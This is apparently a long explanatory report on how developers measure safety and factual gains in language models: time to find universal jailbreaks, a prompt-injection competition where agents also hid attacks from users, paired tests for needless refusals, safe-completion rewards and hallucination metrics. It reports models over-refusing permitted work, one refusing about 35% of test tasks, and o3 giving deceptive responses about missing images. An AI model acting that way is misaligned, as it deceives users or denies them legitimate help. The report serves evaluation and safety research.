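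The times depend on the attackers as well as on the model. Contractors tended to submit examples of borderline injuries, particularly against the more robust classifiers. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more obvious failures, partly because they searched differently. The classifiers had only 304 million parameters, and the researchers think many failures came from limited ability to understand the text. The doubling is therefore a poor guide to what adversarial training would achieve in a modern language model.

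A comparison of how long attackers take to break two models has to include the time spent by attackers who fail. Suppose ten testers have eight hours each. All ten break the old model, after an average of two hours. Only two break the new one, after three hours each, and the other eight give up after eight hours. The testers spent 70 hours on the new model and broke it twice, or once every 35 hours. By this measure, the new model is 17.5 times as hard to break as the old one. Averaging only the successful attempts would give a ratio of just 1.5, because it leaves out the 64 hours spent on unsuccessful attempts. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time by the number of successes. With only two successes, however, the estimate of 35 hours is very uncertain.

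### Whether it helps to raise the attacker's cost

Even if skilled attackers can eventually break every model, training may still be worthwhile because it makes them work harder. OpenAI expects any deep learning model to have some universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests, so it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find one.

The best evidence that this is possible comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body whose experts test models for several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on the later model. The time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025). AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system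 it tested.

That increase does not apply to every subject or company. In one comparison Davies gives, a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards, not to more capable models. The times are for complete systems, so they do not show how much adversarial training contributed.

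Evidence published in 2026 gives some idea of how much effort a successful attack takes, but less of how that effort has changed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a Gray Swan competition in indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan reports in *Your AI agent can be compromised* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. That is about one success for every 31 attempts, even though an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. The average combines strong and weak models, and some participants were probably much better than others.

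OpenAI estimates that in one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, Astra used computation equal to 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, not counting the attackers' own computation. OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks the search found, so the computation needed to find one can't be calculated. The attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made the search easier. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI does not report how many hours they spent. Without matching figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, these results don't show how much harder Astra is to break.

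Automation can also reduce the effort an attack takes, even when the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, was also far more successful than people against GPT-5.1, so the time people need can greatly overstate the effort required of an attacker who has a good model. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is harder to break should therefore run today's attackers against the old model too, instead of relying on times recorded when it was new.

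Making a model harder to jailbreak helps more when attackers must repeat the work for each answer. OpenAI's approach to biological weapons assumes that an attacker would need repeated help with many steps, including problems that come up along the way. If each answer takes hours to obtain, the attacker may give up, or the company may notice and close the account. A universal jailbreak weakens this argument because the attacker can find it once and then reuse or share it until the developer fixes it. Spending seven hours of expert work to find one is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but not for an organised group.

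Making attacks harder gives less protection when one success can do permanent damage. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. He accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model where a prompt injection could cause irreversible harm. His caution is reasonable. Even if all future attempts resembled these 6,000, the success rate could be as high as 0.05%, and 10,000 more attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. A more skilled attacker might succeed in far fewer attempts.

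Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation to test whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop most attackers, so their results do not refute the argument that a defence is useful if it makes attacks harder. A developer who relies on this argument should measure that difficulty directly, by reporting the time, attempts or computation that the same attackers needed per success against each model, and whether they could reuse a successful attack.

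## Checking for needless refusals and lost ability

A model that refused every request would have a 0% failure rate against any attack, but it would be useless. A lower failure rate is therefore an improvement only if the new model still answers the requests it should and can still do the work the earlier model did.

### Testing with pairs of similar requests

Requests for recipes or holiday plans are a poor test of over-refusal, because almost every model answers them. The developer needs permitted requests that look like forbidden ones, and can get them by writing a partner for each harmful request:

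1. For each harmful request, write a similar one that the policy allows. The partner of a request for a phishing email might ask for a training slide that teaches staff to recognise one.
2. If the harmful request uses a jailbreak technique such as role-play, use the same technique in its partner. Otherwise a model that refused all role-play would look perfect.
3. Have someone who knows the policy confirm which request in each pair the model should answer.
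4. Run the old and new models on every request with the same settings. Grade the responses for unsafe content and for needless refusals, including evasive answers that never openly refuse.
5. Report both rates for both models, and plot them with one rate on each axis.
6. Rerun the baseline's ordinary tests of knowledge, coding and other work.

It also helps to count the pairs in which a model handles both requests correctly. A model that refuses everything or answers everything gets half of the individual requests right but none of the pairs.

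The new model is a Pareto improvement if it does better on either the failure rate or the rate of refusing permitted requests, and no worse on the other. If it fails less often but refuses more permitted requests, it may only have become more cautious. To check, the developer can make the old model more cautious too, for instance with a stricter system prompt, until it refuses as many permitted requests as the new one. If the old model's failure rate is then as low as the new model's, the training achieved no more than the prompt did.

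### GPT-4's boundary prompts

OpenAI found that, after safety training, an early version of GPT-4 hedged too much and refused innocuous requests. To teach the model where the limits were, the company used its own models to rewrite prompts that asked for disallowed content. These boundary prompts stayed as close as possible to the originals without asking for anything disallowed. During reinforcement learning, the rubric-based grader checked GPT-4's responses to them, and needless refusals reduced the model's reward.

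A disallowed prompt and its harmless rewritten version share a topic and most of their words, so a model that reacts to alarming words will get one of the two wrong. To earn a high reward on both, a model must respond to what each prompt asks for. The rewriting has to be accurate, because if a rewritten prompt still asks for something harmful, the training penalises the correct refusal.

The company later developed the rubric into the rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that models trained with these rewards were about as safe as models trained with human feedback, refused fewer safe requests, and did no worse on common capability tests.

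### From refusal to safe completion

Boundary prompts still divide requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. Many requests don't fit either group, because a general answer would be harmless but a detailed one would be dangerous. One example is the question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical version of it, but refused to give the same information when the wording hinted at harm.

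GPT-5's training, which OpenAI calls safe completion, judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns from demonstrations to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is the two scores multiplied together. With invented scores, four responses to the same borderline request might earn these rewards:

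| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer, slight violation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full answer, serious violation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A response with a serious violation gets no reward, and a flat refusal gets little. But a sufficiently helpful response with a slight violation can get more reward than a completely safe one, so this reward may encourage small violations.

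OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise, though slightly worse on openly malicious requests. Its unsafe responses were generally less harmful, as one would expect from the reward.

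The safe-completion version's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale that applied only to safe responses. A flat refusal scored 1 and safety advice scored 2, so a more informative refusal was enough to raise the score. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

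Safe completion makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A model that responds to a harmful request with harmless general advice has behaved safely without refusing. A vague response to a permitted request may count as an answer even if it doesn't help the user. The developer should therefore grade how helpful the responses to permitted requests are, as well as whether the model refused.

When OpenAI introduced safe completion, it also relaxed its rules on wrongdoing to forbid only responses that would meaningfully help someone cause harm, so some refusals that had been correct became needless.

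### Recent results from OpenAI

OpenAI published a chart for GPT-6 Astra that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and it reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The results of OpenAI's biology test are less favorable. The table converts the biology scores in the company's July and September 2026 system cards into error rates. The two cards give identical scores for the models they share, so the test was probably the same.

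| Model | Unsafe responses to severe requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses fell by 61%, but refusals of harmless requests doubled. GPT-5.5 was almost as safe as GPT-5.4 and refused far fewer harmless requests. The first column alone would make GPT-5.5 look slightly worse than GPT-5.4.

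Astra was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused twice as many harmless requests, so it was not a Pareto improvement on this test. The doubling may mean very little, because the test may have used only 92 harmless prompts. Six of the seven scores OpenAI has published for harmless requests are exactly what a set of that size would produce. With 92 prompts, Astra would have refused two and GPT-5.6 Sol one.

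When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, it left harmless requests out of the table. The updated model was safer on both kinds of risky biology request that the table still included, but readers could not tell whether the model had also started refusing more harmless requests.

The trade-off is clearer in an outside test of Astra. OpenAI reports that on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of complete systems with safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

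### Recent results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often several models helped with harmful requests and how often they refused permitted ones. Both kinds of request covered the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows the two rates for two of the models. "API" means developer access without a system prompt, and Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product.

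| Model and setting | Helped with harmful requests | Refused permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, API | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Opus 5, API | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude.ai | 1.21% | 0.55% |
| Opus 5, Claude.ai | 1.46% | 0.47% |

Anthropic describes the two models as broadly comparable, but through the API, Opus 5 helped with harmful requests 44% more often (a rise of 1.12 percentage points) and refused permitted ones 74% less often (a fall of 0.26 points). Opus 5 would therefore make fewer mistakes overall only if people sent more than about four permitted requests of this kind for each harmful one. They may well do so, but helping with a harmful request is usually the worse mistake.

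The same model can also be more cautious in one product than in another. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 helped with harmful requests less than half as often as through the API, but refused permitted requests about five times as often. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the system prompt for the better handling of harmful requests, but unlike the API tests, the Claude.ai tests always let the model reason before answering.

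As with its safety scores, Google DeepMind publishes only changes in its score for unjustified refusals. The score rose by 0.84 percentage points from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash, and by another 1.1 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lower is better, so both newer models did slightly worse than their predecessors, though their model cards still describe unjustified refusals as "low".

Gemini 3.7 Flash also did slightly worse on text safety, so its extra refusals came with no improvement there. Changes this small may be due to chance.

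### How a weighting changes the ranking

XSTest is a public set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 refused 15% of them, GPT-4o 11% and o1 8%. The differences were much larger in OpenAI's own test with images and text:

| Model | Unsafe responses | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 52% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1% | 69% |
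| o1 | 4% | 4% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are equally safe here, but GPT-4o is better if needless refusals matter at all, because it makes fewer of them. A developer who looked only at unsafe responses would miss this difference.

Comparing them with o1 requires a judgement about how much worse an unsafe response is than a needless refusal. Suppose that one unsafe response is as bad as *w* needless refusals, and that the model receives equal numbers of harmful and permitted requests. Each model's penalty is *w* times its unsafe rate plus its over-refusal rate:

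| *w* | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 79 | 44 | o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| 20 | 72 | 89 | 84 | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 |
| 50 | 102 | 119 | 204 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 |

The model o1 ranks first if *w* is below 16 and last if *w* is above about 22. Because OpenAI rounded the scores, the threshold of 16 could be anywhere from about 12 to 24.

The mix of requests matters just as much. If people send 100 permitted requests of this kind for every harmful one, o1 ranks first unless an unsafe response is at least 1,600 times as bad as a needless refusal. An unsafe answer to a question about making a weapon might be that bad, but mildly rude language surely isn't. A developer who combines the two rates into one score should therefore choose the weights for each category before the test and also publish both rates.

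### What "ten times more" blocking means

Most of these tests cover only the model, but a product's filters can also block harmless requests. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. This figure could include harmless requests blocked by mistake, and it excludes harmful requests that got through.

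Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. The old safeguards block 100 requests and the new ones block 1,000. Two very different systems would fit that description:

| Safeguards | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 10 | 910 |
| New, first possibility | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| New, second possibility | 150 | 850 | 850 |

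The new safeguards can catch ten times as many harmful requests only if the old ones caught a tenth of them or less. If the old ones caught more, at least part of the increase must have another cause, such as more harmful traffic, more false alarms or a broader definition of "potentially harmful". A broader definition is plausible, because the company's filters deliberately block some cybersecurity work with both legitimate and harmful uses.

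OpenAI reports that its safeguards caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test, but it doesn't report what share of harmless requests they wrongly blocked. Even if that share were only 0.5%, the safeguards would block 806 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones in the example above, so 86% of the blocks would be mistakes. The company acknowledges the inconvenience and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

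Anthropic took a better approach with Opus 5 by measuring both needless blocks and missed harm. It sampled cybersecurity conversations with earlier models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of those the new safeguards would block. It also measured how many harmful examples the safeguards caught. The new safeguards blocked significantly less defensive work than those on Claude Fable 5 and caught nearly as much harmful activity, though the result depends on the language model's labels.

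### Separating refusal from lost ability

A model that refuses a task in a capability test usually gets the same score as one that tries and fails. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated outside tests of Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

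In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of permitted requests through the API, but the test left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. At launch, Anthropic said that these safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate can be much higher in some fields. Vals AI, which used different tasks from Anthropic's, reported that the model refused nearly all biology questions. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms in Fable 5.1. A developer should measure over-refusal both with and without the product's safeguards, and separately for the professions most likely to trigger them.

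Testing the same model with different permissions can show whether a low score comes from refusal or inability. According to OpenAI, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit when it had its standard safeguards. With the permissions given to approved security defenders, it completed 92%, so it clearly had the ability.

For agents, a single score can require both safety and useful work. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83%, which makes the newer model look worse on that measure alone. But each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44% of cases. A model that did nothing would score 0% on this combined measure, even though it would never overwrite a user's changes.

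## Measuring improvements in factual reliability

Factual reliability and safety need different tests, though developers often announce improvements in both together. A long answer may contain twenty true statements and one false one, so the size of a factual improvement depends on whether the developer counts false statements or answers that contain any. A model can also make fewer false statements by declining more questions, just as it can give fewer unsafe responses by over-refusing.

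### What to count

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Developers can measure factual reliability in several ways:

- wrong claims, as a share of all the factual claims in the responses
- responses with at least one wrong claim, as a share of all responses
- wrong answers, as a share of the questions the model attempted
- consistency, or how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question

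The first two can differ greatly because longer responses have more chances to include an error. If 5% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a response with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, while a response with 10 claims has a 40% chance. A developer could report over a third fewer responses with errors just by making the responses half as long.

The third measure leaves out questions that the model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below can be calculated from the others.

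| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right, share of all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |

The newer model gave 65% fewer wrong answers, but also slightly fewer right ones. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

OpenAI argues that models guess partly because most tests give points only for right answers. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while answering "I don't know" scores nothing. The company recommends penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises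 to 75%.

Abstention can also make a decline in reliability look worse than it was. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, as the chatbots adopted web search, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims therefore rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than doubling. If all the other answers were sound, the share of questions that received a good answer also rose, from 51% to 65%.

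### Consistency over repeated runs

When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different answers, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. Different answers to the same question suggest that a model is guessing, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose two models each give wrong answers 20% of the time. Model A is always wrong on the same fifth of the questions, while Model B has an independent 20% chance of error each time it answers a question. Asking each question once would not distinguish them, but asking ten times would. Model A would answer 80% of the questions correctly in all ten runs, and Model B only about 11%.

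Model B is less consistent than Model A, but its errors are easier to catch. If a user asks Model B the same question five times, there is a 94% chance that most of the answers will be right. Repeating a question to Model A never reveals a mistake. A developer should therefore report the share of questions the model gets right in every run and the share it gets wrong in every run, as well as its average accuracy.

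Each run should start a new conversation. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), has found that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. Follow-up questions would therefore measure the chatbot's ability to correct itself rather than its consistency.

OpenAI's factuality results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra do not include a measure of consistency across runs. *BiAxisBias* measured how much models' scores vary when a question is reworded, but not how much they vary when the same question is repeated.

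### GPT-4's 40% claim

In 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was "40% more likely to produce factual responses than GPT-3.5" in its internal tests. Its launch announcement described the result as a 40% higher score on tests designed to provoke factual errors. The system card instead gives gains in percentage points on two kinds of test.

A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model should use only a given text but adds information that isn't in it, such as a detail in a summary that was not in the article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world that doesn't depend on any particular text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

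The 40% and 19-point gains probably describe the same test. If so, GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, because 19 is 40% of 47.5. GPT-4 would still have failed about a third of the time, 36% less often than GPT-3.5.

For the open-domain test, OpenAI collected real responses that had been flagged as false, reviewed them and established the correct facts where it could. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 before GPT-4's release, so many of these responses were probably GPT-3.5's mistakes. That would be another case of selection against the baseline, which would exaggerate the improvement.

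OpenAI also used errors flagged by ChatGPT users for training. It collected further comparisons between responses, labelled by which was better, and used them to train the reward model. For closed-domain errors, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce the comparisons itself:

1. GPT-4 responds to a prompt.
2. GPT-4 lists any hallucinations in the response. If it finds none, the process ends there for that prompt.
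3. GPT-4 rewrites the response without the hallucinations it listed.
4. GPT-4 checks the new version. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a pair. Otherwise, the process repeats up to five times.

The reward model then learns to score the rewrite above the original. This produces training data cheaply, but errors that GPT-4 overlooks can remain in the rewrite. OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a grader in the closed-domain test, alongside human evaluation. Part of the 29-point gain could therefore come from GPT-4 learning to avoid the errors it can recognise, while others remain.

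### Why NewsGuard found the opposite

Soon after GPT-4's release, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, described a NewsGuard test that seemed to contradict OpenAI. Analysts gave ChatGPT prompts based on 100 well-known false narratives, such as conspiracy theories about vaccines. ChatGPT produced 80 of the narratives when running on GPT-3.5 and all 100 when running on GPT-4.

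Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The two models' results differed on 20 narratives, and GPT-4 failed on all 20. If the models were equally reliable, a split that uneven would occur about once in 500,000 tests.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Many of NewsGuard's prompts asked for false content, such as an article in a conspiracy theorist's voice that included no evidence against the theory. A model could pass only by refusing or correcting the user. In OpenAI's test, the users presumably wanted a true answer. GPT-4 could be better at answering truthfully and still be more likely to write falsehoods on request.

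GPT-4's greater ability may have made the second problem worse. Arvanitis and colleagues found that its false articles were more detailed and convincing, and that it was better at imitating particular people and news outlets. Wang and colleagues likewise linked GPT-4's toxic responses to its skill at following instructions.

NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it ended by debunking the claim. Excluding responses with disclaimers would have widened the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 declined to advance the narrative in 20 of its 100 responses. It included disclaimers in 51 responses, and GPT-4 included them in 23. GPT-3.5 therefore gave at most 49 false responses without a disclaimer, compared with 77 for GPT-4.

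The result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, because OpenAI's usage policies prohibited disinformation. But OpenAI did not include disinformation in its examples of the categories it tested, so the tests may have contained few requests like NewsGuard's. Microsoft backed NewsGuard and had invested heavily in OpenAI, according to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds*, so NewsGuard had no obvious interest in embarrassing OpenAI.

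A 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard is closer to a test of truthfulness. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. A response succeeded only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

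On average, the chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. This doesn't show how much they have improved since 2023, because nobody asked them to write propaganda in this test. The test is also too small to compare chatbots closely. With 30 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points, even if the two questions about each story count as independent.

### How OpenAI measured GPT-5's improvement

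When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed that the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. It also claimed that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain one than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. Both claims, which TechInformed quoted in full, were about responses with web search.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the test, in which the models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for minor and major errors. The first three rows of the table come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart OpenAI published with the card. The last row gives results on SimpleQA without web access. The fast version of GPT-5 is gpt-5-main,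 and the reasoning version is gpt-5-thinking.

| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Change | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | −26% | 12.7% | 4.5% | −65% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | −44% | 22.0% | 4.8% | −78% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | −13% | 7.7 | 7.2 | −6% |
| Wrong SimpleQA answers, of all questions | 52% | 47% | −10% | 46% | 40% | −13% |

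The announced 45% and 80% are probably rounded from the 44% and 78% in the second row. That row counts only major errors, which OpenAI didn't mention in the announcement. If OpenAI had counted wrong claims instead, its headline figures would have been 26% and 65%.

GPT-5 also made fewer claims, but this explains less than half of the improvement. The fast version made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o. If each claim had been as likely to contain a major error as before, this 16% drop would have reduced the share of responses with a major error by at most about 16%, compared with the observed 44%.

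The choice of baseline doesn't explain much either. Techzine reported that o3 tended to make more assertions, and so more correct and incorrect ones, which could have made it easy to beat. But in OpenAI's test, gpt-5-thinking also had 77% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o did, a reduction nearly as large as the one relative to o3.

The grader is a bigger source of uncertainty. When people checked the claims independently, they agreed with the grader only 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than people did. This is reassuring, but 25% disagreement is large compared with the measured rates of wrong claims, which range from 4.5% to 12.9%. OpenAI also didn't report agreement for each model, so readers can't tell whether the grader treated old and new models alike.

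The results were very different on LongFact and FActScore, two public collections of questions that call for long answers. On these, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without web access. o3 also graded the answers. One copy listed the claims in each answer, and other copies checked them online in batches of ten. If o3 tended to miss the kinds of mistake it made itself, the tests understated gpt-5-thinking's lead.

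At the other extreme, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o on a public leaderboard, a reduction of only 6%. A claimed percentage reduction in GPT-5's hallucinations therefore means little without the name of the test and the model version.

### Errors that users flagged

More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law.

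OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged, measuring whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The gains were largest at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI published the results as a chart and did not give the rates in the text.

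OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially likely to produce hallucinations, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test may also be biased against GPT-5.6 Sol if many of the flagged errors were Sol's own. OpenAI could check for this by reporting results separately according to which model made the original error.

### What AA-Omniscience divides by what

An outside test, AA-Omniscience, shows that the phrase "hallucination rate" can be misleading. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. In the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that most other tests encourage overconfidence by rewarding guesses.

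The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which defines the rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Because the formula leaves out right answers, the rate is not the chance that an answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score that is a more useful guide to that chance. The score runs from −100 to 100, adding points for right answers, subtracting them for wrong ones and ignoring refusals.

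Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, is therefore about 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. Because of rounding, the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%.

Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented model that also has a rate of 8%, to show how a model that knows little can do well on this measure.

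| Result per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 10 |
| Wrong | 12 | 7 |
| Partial or not attempted | 9 | 83 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong, share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 41% |

Users should trust an answer from the invented model much less than one from Fable 5.2, even though the invented model has a lower hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging what a model does when it reaches the limits of its knowledge.

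Scores from the two versions of the test also aren't comparable. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, left out questions that had become too easy, so most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that developers have not gained much by training on the public ones.

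### Whether safety training also improves accuracy

OpenAI has reported gains in safety and accuracy together, but it hasn't shown that adversarial training for safety caused any of the gain in accuracy. Evidence from its own models suggests the two gains are largely separate.

OpenAI used attempts to get round GPT-4's rules to help teach it what to refuse, and used flagged errors and rewritten responses to teach it to avoid false statements. On TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning and much better afterwards. OpenAI credited its measures against hallucination with raising accuracy on such tests from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

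OpenAI reported that fine-tuning also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Before fine-tuning, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right. OpenAI didn't identify which part of the training was responsible for the decline.

A model can become more accurate without becoming safer. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main had 44% fewer responses with a major factual error, but in OpenAI's jailbreak tests it did slightly worse in three of four categories and slightly better in the other. It also did significantly worse on two kinds of disallowed content in ordinary conversations.

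Training a model on failures of honesty does seem to make it more honest. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete, such as questions about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting the problem. In a test with all the images removed, OpenAI classified 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% of o3's. The test closely resembled the training, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of falsehood.

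To find out whether safety training itself improves accuracy, a developer could give the same factual questions to two versions of a model, one trained with the adversarial safety prompts and one without. The results should include the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. Otherwise, a model that only declined more questions would appear more accurate.

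## Relating test results to behaviour after release

Most safety tests use prompts that developers chose because models tend to fail on them. Few people send such prompts, so the failure rate on these tests is much higher than in ordinary use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of a set of difficult conversations. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that graders would mark 0.056% of the model's turns as possible violations, about 320 times lower. Much of the gap arises because few ordinary conversations involve anything close to harassment.

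### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A model's overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests it receives:

overall rate = sum over request types of (share of requests × failure rate on that type)

In this invented example, adversarial training reduces failures on jailbreak attempts by 80% and changes nothing else:

| Type of request | Requests | Failure rate, old and new | Old model's failures | New model's failures |
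|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 989,900 | 0.05%, 0.05% | 495 | 495 |
| Sensitive | 10,000 | 2%, 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 100 | 50%, 10% | 50 | 10 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 0.0745%, 0.0705% | 745 | 705 |

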